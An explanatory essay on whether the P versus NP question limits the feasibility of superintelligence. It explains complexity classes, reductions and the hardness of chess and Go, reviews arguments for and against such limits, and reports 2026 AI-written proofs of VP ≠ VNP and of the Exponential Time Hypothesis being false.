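# Whether the P versus NP question bears on the feasibility of superintelligence

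## What P versus NP asks, and what is meant by superintelligence

P versus NP is the best-known open question in computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. Roughly, the question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In Sudoku, for example, anyone can check a finished grid in a minute, but filling one in may take an afternoon. Stephen Cook posed the question in 1971, Leonid Levin reached the same ideas independently in the Soviet Union, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Most theorists believe the answer is no, written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

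Superintelligence usually means a machine that would far outdo people at nearly every kind of thinking. Some people argue that such a machine would need P to equal NP, and conclude that it is probably impossible, or at least much weaker than its proponents expect. Others reply that intelligence does not need a general method for solving hard problems. Judging between these views requires exact definitions, because "problem", "solve" and "quickly" have technical meanings in the P versus NP question.

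### Checking and finding

Take three variables, x, y and z, each either true or false, and a formula made of five clauses. A clause is true when at least one of its three parts is true, and the formula is true when all five clauses are. Each clause rules out exactly one way of setting the variables:

| Clause | The one assignment that breaks it |
|---|---|
| x or y or z | all three false |
| not-x or y or z | only x true |
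| x or not-y or z | only y true |
| x or y or not-z | only z true |
| not-x or not-y or not-z | all three true |

Three variables allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments. The clauses rule out five, leaving the three in which exactly two variables are true. Logicians call the formula satisfiable because at least one assignment makes it true. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable, and 3-SAT is the version in which every clause has three parts. The formula above is one instance, or particular input, of 3-SAT. P versus NP is about whole problems, each with infinitely many instances, and not about any single instance.

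A single satisfying assignment, such as x and y true and z false, proves that the formula is satisfiable. Checking the proof means finding one true part in each clause, which takes at most fifteen look-ups. Adding three clauses that rule out the three satisfying assignments makes the formula unsatisfiable, but the obvious way to prove that is to go through all eight assignments.

Checking all eight assignments is easy. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, checking one assignment still takes at most 1,200 look-ups, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible assignments. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them a second would need roughly 40,000 years to check them all. Adding ten variables would multiply that time by 1,024.

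Complexity theorists judge an algorithm's speed by how its running time grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves correctly on every instance in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "not polynomial", and the name refers to an imaginary machine that guesses a proof and then checks it.) Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can find the answer in polynomial time doesn't need a proof. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether NP also contains problems that are not in P.

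Sticking to yes-or-no questions loses little, because a fast algorithm that only determines whether a formula is satisfiable could also be used to find a satisfying assignment. With x set to true in the five-clause formula, the algorithm returns yes. With y set to true as well, it returns yes again. With z also set to true, it returns no, so z must be false. For a formula with a hundred variables, this method would find a satisfying assignment in a hundred runs.

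### One problem in many disguises

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a more everyday example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Theorists call such a group a clique, and nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

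3-SAT can be translated into clique, even though clique doesn't involve logic. The five-clause formula becomes a set of fifteen people, one for each part of each clause. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and their parts don't contradict each other, as x and not-x would. Any five mutual friends must therefore come from five different clauses, and their parts can all be true at once, which gives an assignment that makes every clause true. For example, the assignment with x and y true and z false corresponds to the group x, y, x, x, not-z. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the fifteen people include five mutual friends, so a fast method for clique would also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

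A translation of this kind, which takes polynomial time and preserves the answer, is called a reduction. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Cook and Levin proved that SAT is NP-complete by writing out the run of a proof-checking program as one long formula. The formula's variables record the contents of the computer's memory at each step, and its clauses force each step to follow from the one before. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some proof passes the check. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 problems, including clique, are NP-complete. Fortnow now puts the number of known NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. If P ≠ NP, none of them has such an algorithm.

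The travelling salesman problem is the NP-hard problem that comes up most often in arguments about intelligence. Given a list of cities and the distances between them, the task is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. Twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. In the yes-or-no version, the task is to decide whether there is a route within a given limit, such as 1,000 kilometres. This version is NP-complete because it is NP-hard and a proposed route can be checked quickly by adding up its distances. The original task is NP-hard but not NP-complete, because only yes-or-no problems can be NP-complete. Even when given the shortest route, nobody knows a quick way to confirm in general that no shorter one exists.

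A larger class, EXPTIME, holds the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time, meaning the number of steps can grow like 2 raised to a polynomial in the input's length. It contains all of NP, because exponential time is enough to try every possible proof. It also contains problems that are known not to be in P. One is deciding whether a given program stops within k steps, where k is written in ordinary digits. A thirty-digit k fits on one line, but running the program to check could take almost 10³⁰ steps.

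The proof that P differs from EXPTIME dates from the 1960s and uses a technique called diagonalisation. It constructs a program D that takes the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text for an exponential number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. D finishes in exponential time. No polynomial-time program can agree with D on every input, because D contradicts each one on that program's own text (padded with blank lines if D needs more time to finish the run). Since P lies inside NP and NP lies inside EXPTIME, either P differs from NP, or NP differs from EXPTIME, or both, but nobody has proved which.

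### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His 1998 definition used the best human brains as the comparison. Combining the two definitions, a superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive tasks.

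The definition of superintelligence compares a system with people. It excludes a chess program, however strong, because chess is only one task. But it does not require the system to find perfect answers, solve every instance of a problem, or stay fast as inputs grow without limit. A machine that planned delivery routes far better than any human dispatcher would meet the standard for that task even if its routes were not the shortest possible. The definitions of P and NP do not refer to people. Any argument from P versus NP to the feasibility of superintelligence therefore needs a premise that connects the two, and the dispute is largely about that premise.

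The word "feasible" also often covers three separate questions: whether a superintelligence can exist, how fast one could arise once machines take over the work of improving machines, and how much it could do. A sound argument that no computer can break a well-made cipher would limit what a superintelligence could do, but would not show that one cannot exist. An argument that each round of improvement is harder than the last bears on speed. To bear on existence, a result about computation would have to show that the best human minds are already close to a limit, which is a much stronger claim than that a limit exists.

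### Where the question stood in December 2026

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, and Fortnow now ranks it as the biggest open problem in all of mathematics. Its main rival had been the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician unveiled an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis on 20 November.

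Gasarch has polled theorists and other interested people on the question three times, and published the latest results in 2019 in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought P ≠ NP, compared with 126 of 152 in 2012 and 109 of 124 in 2019. Some of the rise in that share comes from a drop in undecided answers. In 2002, 22 people said they did not know, and in 2019 nobody did, which Gasarch suspects was partly because the poll had switched to an online form with yes-or-no boxes. The number who thought P = NP also rose, from 9 to 12 to 15. But among the people Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem, 99% chose P ≠ NP in 2019.

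The nearest thing to progress since then came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and, later the same day, OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant proposed this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is found by choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplying the chosen entries together, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

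The change of sign greatly affects how hard the sum is to compute. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but Gaussian elimination, a standard method, computes the determinant in only thousands of steps by avoiding the long sum. No one has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. Fortnow sets out the theory in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit is a computation that uses only additions and multiplications and can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials, of moderate degree, that circuits of polynomial size can compute, including the determinant. VNP contains the polynomials that arise from adding up exponentially many values of a polynomial in VP. The permanent is in VNP and is as hard as anything there, so VP ≠ VNP is equivalent to saying that no circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent.

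Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds in the two papers. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table needs a circuit of size at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c; OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k·log n), and c·(log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k·log n for every k, so no circuit of polynomial size is enough. But the bound grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. If c were 1, the bound for a table with a million rows would be only about n^2.7, whereas the best known method takes around 2ⁿ steps.

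None of this settles P versus NP, because algebraic circuits can only add and multiply. An ordinary program can also inspect single digits, compare them and branch, so it might compute the permanent efficiently by a method that no algebraic circuit can use. Fortnow gives an example of how much the two kinds of computation can differ. Feeding random numbers to an algebraic circuit is enough to test whether it always outputs zero, but the matching question about a logical circuit, whether it ever outputs "true", is SAT. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge told *New Scientist* the advance went far beyond earlier mathematical techniques, and that Varun Kanade of Oxford told the magazine P versus NP itself still needs new methods.

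A proof that P ≠ NP is hard to find mainly because diagonalisation, the method used to prove that P differs from EXPTIME, provably fails here. Diagonalisation works by running other programs, and it works just as well if every program can consult an imaginary "oracle" that answers some fixed kind of question in one step. Theorists have known since 1975 that P equals NP with some oracles and differs from NP with others, so an argument that works the same way with every oracle cannot decide the question. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), Fortnow sees no other viable approach. He also stressed that a proof must rule out every possible polynomial-time algorithm, including bizarre ones that do no searching. This requirement alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because the EXPTIME proof also rules out every polynomial-time algorithm and is only a paragraph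 long.

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had put the chance that P ≠ NP at 97%. Aaronson lowered it to 95% after AI-written proofs refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT, and raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the refutation. These figures are one person's judgements, not measurements, but they changed little after two results that would each once have been the biggest of its decade.

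Experts disagree widely about how soon P versus NP will be settled. Two days after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) of feeling for the first time "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Aaronson was reacting to an OpenAI proof that multiplying two large n × n tables takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer, and had never expected that kind of result to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Fortnow expects no proof within a lifetime, "by man or machine". When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought a resolution of P versus NP any closer.

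Fortnow's AI forecasts have a mixed record. His June post relied partly on the "huge chasm" between the problems AI was then solving and the Millennium Prize Problems, but one of the Prize Problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was resolved five months later. His point about missing techniques has held up better, because the new lower bounds for the permanent and for multiplying tables both count arithmetic operations, and neither applies to general computation.

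### Three claims

Arguments that link P versus NP to superintelligence come down to three claims, which are independent enough to need separate tests.

1. **Superintelligence needs P = NP.** If it does, then P ≠ NP would rule superintelligence out, or keep it weak.

2. **P = NP would deliver superintelligence.** A fast enough algorithm would find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, a prospect that Kurt Gödel raised in a letter in 1956. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) recalls the joke that whoever proved P = NP would collect $7 million, by using it to win the other six Millennium Prizes. But as Basu and Sabin note, a proof that P = NP need not come with a method fast enough to use.

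3. **The answer hardly matters.** Fortnow points out that P = NP could be true with an algorithm too slow ever to run, and that P ≠ NP could be true while existing software copes well with the instances people care about. In Hemaspaandra's column, 58% of Gasarch's 2019 respondents thought that a proof of P = NP would have a big effect on practical computing, and only 19% thought so of a proof of P ≠ NP. By November 2026 Fortnow was asking what, apart from breaking codes, anyone could do with P = NP that other means do not already allow.

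## The argument that superintelligence would need P to equal NP

Michael Rabin, one of the founders of complexity theory, predicted in 1974 that results about intractability would inevitably constrain AI, because many reasoning tasks involve logical deduction. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts this prediction, which Rabin made two years after Karp published his list of NP-complete problems.

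Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gave a more recent version of the argument. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh 2016) offers six arguments against a technological singularity, meaning a point at which a machine starts redesigning itself and its intelligence grows exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. One concerns computational complexity. Even exponentially improving computers cannot keep up with an algorithm whose computing needs grow faster than exponentially, and no amount of speed helps with undecidable problems, which no program can solve. Walsh admits that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases and that AI mostly relies on heuristics, methods that often work but carry no guarantee. But heuristics have limits too, and he expects some classes of problems to be beyond even a superhuman intelligence. He did think such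 an intelligence was coming, probably within 30 or 40 years, and was arguing only against runaway growth. The passage on complexity doesn't mention P versus NP.

Keith Adams, an investor who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research laboratory, mentions the P versus NP question in *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). Adams complains that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word, unlike "hardness", has no technical definition. The essay's examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman problem, SAT and the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. If P ≠ NP, no program solves these efficiently, however clever its designer, so Adams argues that hard problems would limit a superintelligence just as they limit people. Adams concludes that fears of superintelligence are too vague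 to justify extreme measures against AI research. The essay is an opinion piece on an investment firm's website and contains no new technical result.

Two other writers come closer to denying that superintelligence is possible. Geist (2015) criticized Bostrom's book in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had found that answering a query could take exponential time in the worst case, even when a program stored its knowledge in a very simple language. A machine might therefore know far more than a person but need longer and longer to use what it knew. Geist called Bostrom's superintelligence "a practical impossibility", but granted that these obstacles do not prevent human-level AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the link to P versus NP explicit in *Efficiency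 Theory* (2011), which states that a proof that P does not equal NP would imply an upper limit on intelligence. He evidently didn't think the limit was low, since in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) he answered Walsh's six arguments and leaned towards expecting a singularity.

None of these authors says outright that superintelligence is impossible because P ≠ NP. *The complexity cliff*, a post that the discussion forum LessWrong rejected as machine-written, comes closest, but even it describes a superintelligence that already exists and then hits a "wall". The strong form of the argument is therefore mostly a reconstruction. It still matters because it is the version in which P versus NP would decide whether superintelligence can exist.

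### The two forms

The strong form runs as follows.

1. Planning, design, scheduling, proof and prediction contain NP-hard problems.
2. If P ≠ NP, no machine solves NP-hard problems efficiently.
3. A superintelligence would have to solve them efficiently.
4. P ≠ NP.
5. So there can be no superintelligence.

The conclusion follows if "solve efficiently" means the same thing in lines 2 and 3. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) argues similarly that if the ethical problems a moral machine must work through are NP-hard, and P ≠ NP, then nobody should expect the machine to solve them efficiently.

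The weak form lets superintelligence exist but gives it little to do that people cannot. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, pieces together a version from several writers before rejecting it, and it comes to roughly this:

1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent contain NP-hard problems.
2. The cost of these problems rises so steeply that even the best agent can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
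3. Handling slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
4. So a machine far more capable than any human would achieve only a little more.

The second line of argument is somewhat intuitive. If two machines test logical formulas by checking every assignment, and one is a thousand times faster, the faster machine can handle fewer than ten extra variables in the same time. But this assumes that no method is much better than checking every assignment.

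P ≠ NP does not guarantee that, because it rules out only polynomial time. As far as anyone knows, 3-SAT could have an algorithm that takes about n^(log n) steps for n variables even if P ≠ NP. The computer in the earlier example, which needed 40,000 years to go through the assignments of 100 variables, would finish that many steps in about 20 microseconds (taking logarithms to base 2). The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have ruled out such an algorithm by implying that 3-SAT requires exponential time, but AI-written proofs have refuted it. The refutation doesn't make 3-SAT easy, but it leaves the weak form in need of evidence beyond P ≠ NP about how steeply running times rise.

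### Hard problems in ordinary work

The first premise is largely sound. In a survey for *Communications of the ACM*, Fortnow lists NP-complete problems from several fields. Biologists look for the DNA sequence that best fits a collection of fragments, or the best way to thread a protein's amino acid chain through a known three-dimensional shape. Physicists look for the lowest-energy state of the Ising model, a simplified picture of a magnet. Economists look for Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and some versions of that search are NP-complete when the equilibrium must have a particular property. Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a short proof is also NP-complete.

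NP-hard problems also arise in offices and households. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, another forum post, gives the example of a college registrar scheduling exams so that no student has two at once. Each course is a point on a diagram, a line joins any two courses that share a student, and each time slot is a colour. The registrar must colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, which is a classic NP-hard problem when slots are scarce. Packing a suitcase under an airline's weight limit is a knapsack problem, and a round of errands is a small travelling salesman problem.

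These results apply only to tasks that someone has stated mathematically. The same post gives software architecture and wedding seating as examples, but much of the skill in such jobs lies in deciding what to measure. No theorem covers "a good seating plan" until someone expresses in numbers which guests should sit together.

Planning a sequence of actions, in a standard formal version, is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* notes that problems of this kind could stay intractable even if P = NP. So if superintelligence required an efficient solution to every task an intelligent agent might face, P = NP might not be enough. Chess extended to boards of any size is provably outside P, whatever the answer to P versus NP, yet machines beat the best humans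 on the ordinary board.

### What "solve" has to mean

In the second premise, "solve" has the same strict meaning as in the definition of P, which is to give the right answer on every instance of every size. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 forum post, concludes that if P ≠ NP, no one, not even a superintelligence, could run an algorithm that always solves arbitrary instances of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but someone might still solve any particular instance by exploiting a regularity in it.

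If P ≠ NP, any fast program for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many instances. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the correct answers and have a fast program that never failed. But P ≠ NP doesn't determine which instances the program fails on, and they might all be enormous, or so unusual that nobody ever encounters one.

Arguments about AI often apply a hardness result for a general problem to a single case of it. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* gives the example of someone with eight errands and a three-hour route from a navigation app, and claims that finding out whether a shorter route exists is NP-hard and takes exponential time. But eight errands can be ordered in only 40,320 ways, and a laptop can check them all in well under a second. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard because of how computing time grows as stops are added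 without limit, which doesn't show that the problem is hard for eight stops.

The second premise's "no machine" also covers every machine that physics allows, including quantum computers, while P and NP are defined by what ordinary computers can do. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that no physically possible machine can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Aaronson calls this the NP Hardness Assumption in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*. Most theorists would probably accept it, but it is a claim about the physical world and would not follow from a proof that P ≠ NP.

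If "solve" means solve exactly, the third premise requires a superintelligence to find the shortest route through every possible list of cities, however long, in polynomial time. Nothing in Bostrom's definition requires this, and people do without it. A commenter on *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* points out that when travellers pack, they leave something behind or buy a bigger suitcase rather than solve the knapsack problem.

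"Solving" a problem could instead mean finding good answers to the cases that come up. The third premise then becomes reasonable, since a machine that planned and designed badly would not count as superintelligent. But the second premise no longer follows from P ≠ NP, which does not rule out good answers to common cases. Walsh's remark about the limits of heuristics is an attempt to fill this gap, but it relies on approximation theorems, and the standard ones also concern the worst case.

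In the comments under *Many common problems are NP-hard*, its author retreats to the much smaller claim that complexity is "a soft limit in some circumstances" and shows that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent.

### What human brains prove

Brains are physical objects that produce human-level intelligence. A theorem that ruled out any machine able to plan, design and prove things as well as people do would therefore rule out people too, unless brains do something that no machine could imitate. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson sees no reason why a computer couldn't simulate the brain, neuron by neuron if necessary. He says it is a very common misunderstanding that P ≠ NP would stop computers from ever replacing human mathematicians.

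The objection doesn't depend on a theory of how brains think. If brains work without a fast general method for NP-hard problems, a machine can too. If brains do have such a method, then physics permits it, and engineers could in principle build a device that uses it. Either way, human-level machines are possible even if NP-hard problems are hard to solve.

However, brains are evidence only for the level of intelligence that brains have reached. A ceiling just above the best humans would be compatible with everything in the last two paragraphs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) observes that in a world with human-level machines but no superintelligence, the general intelligence of humans and machines would, on the whole, level out. That would be an odd coincidence, because nothing about evolution would make it stop exactly at a limit set by mathematics. P ≠ NP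 doesn't help to locate any such limit. Walsh, who believes in limits, sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to them, and little reason to suppose that they are far beyond it.

Even if P ≠ NP, a machine could surpass humans by thinking faster. If a computer can simulate a brain, then a computer that runs a thousand times faster than the brain can do a year of its thinking in about nine hours. P ≠ NP concerns how running time grows with the size of a problem, so it doesn't rule out constant-factor speedups like this one. Walsh replies, adapting a point from the novelist Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a fair warning about speed in general, but it has less force for a sped-up version of an excellent mathematician, who can already do mathematics. Speed still might not produce ideas that no human would reach in any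 amount of time.

Others accept that a machine could run a human-level mind but doubt that anyone could find the right program. *Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that creating such a program from scratch may be an intractable problem. Evolution produced human intelligence, but perhaps only by a stroke of luck. Humans could only exist where that luck occurred, so their existence is little evidence of the odds. This answers the argument from brains, because something can exist and still be hard to find. But the objection is much weaker now that AI systems have written a proof of VP ≠ VNP, because engineers have evidently found programs that can do a good part of what research mathematicians do.

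### Superhuman means better than humans

I. J. Good, the mathematician who coined "intelligence explosion" in 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition, which Walsh quotes, compares machines with people, as Bostrom's does. P ≠ NP would restrict both machines and people. Nobody has shown that people have a fast general method for NP-complete problems, so lacking one would not make a machine less capable than people.

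In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that robots would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity. Imperfect heuristics would be enough if they were better than the imperfect ones evolution gave us. In the poll responses, he adds that people often want only a better solution than their competitors have. He also says that the only thing P ≠ NP suggests about robots that had overtaken us is that they, like us today, would have no general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery. A machine could still be the best mathematician in the world without such a method.

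Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, overlooked the comparison between people and machines in another passage that Gwern quotes. He argued that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, so people who can push forward the boundary of hard problems need not worry, for now at least, about running out of work. There will be work left to do, but people will keep it only if they are better at it than machines, and the fact that a problem is hard for every computer is no reason to expect people to be better at it.

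This objection is less damaging to the weak form, which already compares machines with people. The weak form implies that humans are close enough to the best achievable performance that a machine can't get far ahead. That might be true of some tasks and false of others. We would have to measure how much room for improvement people have left, because we can't infer it from P ≠ NP. It is also doubtful that slightly better answers bring only slightly greater rewards where rivals compete directly, since a contractor whose plan is 2% cheaper may win the whole contract.

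Adams's image of a box has a similar weakness. If hard problems limit a superintelligence just as they limit us, it could still be dangerous, since people built hydrogen bombs within the same limits. Adams makes a stronger case in proposing that engineers deliberately build obstacles to AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do to protect messages. This requires more than P ≠ NP, because the problems must be hard on typical instances as well as in the worst case, but the approach has a good record against human attackers. *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that some ciphers will withstand even a superintelligence, but expresses doubt that this would protect anyone. An attacker that cannot break the cipher on a bitcoin wallet can still target the wallet's owner or the computer that holds the key.

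## Growth rates and problems of a fixed size

P and NP are defined by how running time grows with the length of the input, so a problem can be NP-hard and still be easy at a small fixed size, as the travelling salesman problem is with eight stops. An algorithm that takes 10⁵⁰ × n steps on an input of length n counts as fast because its running time is proportional to n, but no computer will ever finish running it, even on a single letter.

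The definition of P also ignores the size of the exponent. An algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would put a problem in P, and one that took 1.001ⁿ steps would not, because its running time is exponential. Yet the exponential algorithm is faster for every input length from 2 to about 1.4 million.

| Input length n | n¹⁰⁰ steps | 1.001ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.002 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰⁰ | 2.7 |
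| 40,000 | 1.6 × 10⁴⁶⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁶⁰⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴³⁴ |
| 2,000,000 | 1.3 × 10⁶³⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁸⁶⁸ |

A computer running 10¹⁸ steps per second would finish the exponential algorithm on an input of length 40,000 in about a quarter of a second, but would need 40,000 years to run the polynomial algorithm on an input of length 2. The polynomial algorithm eventually becomes faster, but only on inputs so long that both algorithms need at least about 10⁶¹⁵ steps.

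A problem with only finitely many inputs is always in P, because a program can store a table of the answers. So a theorem that puts a problem outside P has to be about infinitely many inputs, and it would remain true even if every input shorter than a trillion characters were easy.

### Chess and Go

Chess and Go are useful test cases because their hardness has been proved, not just conjectured. In generalized chess, the board has n × n squares, each side has one king, and the number of other pieces grows with the board. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is in EXPTIME and every other problem in EXPTIME reduces to it.

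Showing that the problem belongs to EXPTIME is fairly easy. Each square is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements, and a program can list them all and work backwards. It marks the positions in which White has given checkmate, then those from which White can move to a marked position, then those in which Black is forced to move to one, and so on until there is nothing new to mark. The harder part of the proof was to build chess positions that imitate a game, played on logical formulas, that theorists already knew to be EXPTIME-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for generalized chess would therefore put all of EXPTIME inside P. The diagonalisation proof rules that out, so no such algorithm exists, whether or not P equals NP.

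The result depends on the rules. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof needs games that can last exponentially many moves, so it leaves out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. With that rule, games last only polynomially many moves and the problem falls into PSPACE, and nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ. In 1983, J. M. Robson proved that generalized Go is EXPTIME-complete under the basic ko rule, which forbids a player from immediately recreating the previous position. His proof does not cover versions of Go that forbid any earlier position from recurring.

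Despite these theorems, engines beat people on the standard boards. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016, and later engines are much stronger. A machine can therefore be far better than people at a problem even if no fast algorithm solves it in general.

But the theorems do not apply to a board of fixed size, so the engines have not overcome them either. Standard chess has about 10⁴⁴ or 10⁴⁵ legal positions and standard Go about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰. Both numbers are finite, so a table of perfect moves exists mathematically for each game, although nobody could build the one for Go. The theorems are also about perfect play, which the engines do not achieve and do not need in order to beat a world champion. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against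 KataGo, a leading Go program, by using a strategy that another program had discovered.

Nearly every task that matters in practice is finite, so the finite board is a weak reason for someone who believes that complexity limits AI to reject chess as an example. A delivery firm has a certain number of vans and a hospital has a certain number of nurses, and a theorem about unlimited growth applies no more directly to them than to an 8 × 8 board. A finite task can still be hard, though. An attacker may have no hope of finding a cipher key of fixed length, for example. Someone has to work out or measure how much computation a task needs at the size in question.

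### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems proved that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows more slowly with input size than most theorists had believed. This result can be used to test the opposite case, how much an asymptotic improvement helps with inputs of realistic size.

Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, but theorists have known faster methods for decades. The consultant John D. Cook describes one of them in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026).

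Monien and Speckenmeyer's 1985 algorithm takes about 1.618ⁿ steps for n variables. With 100 variables, it would take about 13 minutes at the same speed that gave the 40,000-year estimate.

Since 1.618ⁿ equals 2^(0.694n), the 1985 algorithm reduces the exponent from n to 0.694n. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

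OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation the next day, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and dates the core algorithm to 16 October, when an internal Claude model found it without human input. Both algorithms count a formula's satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same bound for both companies' algorithms:

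2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)), for some constant C.

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for every positive c the exponent eventually falls below cn, which contradicts the hypothesis. OpenAI also proved a slightly better bound, without the log log n, for formulas whose number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables.

OpenAI's paper contains two methods, and the one in its main text relies on splitting a formula into parts. If 100 variables fell into two groups of 50 and no clause linked the groups, a program could count the solutions for each group and multiply the counts, in about 2 × 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm constructs a family of altered formulas, some of which nearly do, and works back from them to the original.

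Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate the method with two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both, but the clauses share y, so a program can't count each clause's solutions separately and multiply. Suppose a blend, (1 − T) × y + T × z, replaces y in the second clause. At T = 0 the blend is y, and at T = 1 it is z, so the clause becomes "z or z" and no longer shares a variable with "x or y". The first clause then has three solutions and the second has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. For values of T in between, the total doesn't count anything, but it follows the line 5 − 2T. The program can use the line's height at T = 1, which is 3, and its slope, which is −2, to work back to the height at T = 0, which is the correct count, 5. Larger formulas produce curves instead of lines, so the program needs more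 points and more rates of change, and the rates of change take a lot of computation.

### What the new algorithms save

With C set to 1 and a million variables, the exponent in the new bound is about 0.97n if the logarithms are to base 2, and about 0.71n if they are natural logarithms, which OpenAI's paper uses. Theorists treat these as the same bound because, as n grows, changing the base only changes the constant. Even the lower figure means more than 2^700,000 steps. It is also slightly worse than the 0.694n of the 1985 algorithm, although that algorithm only decides whether a solution exists.

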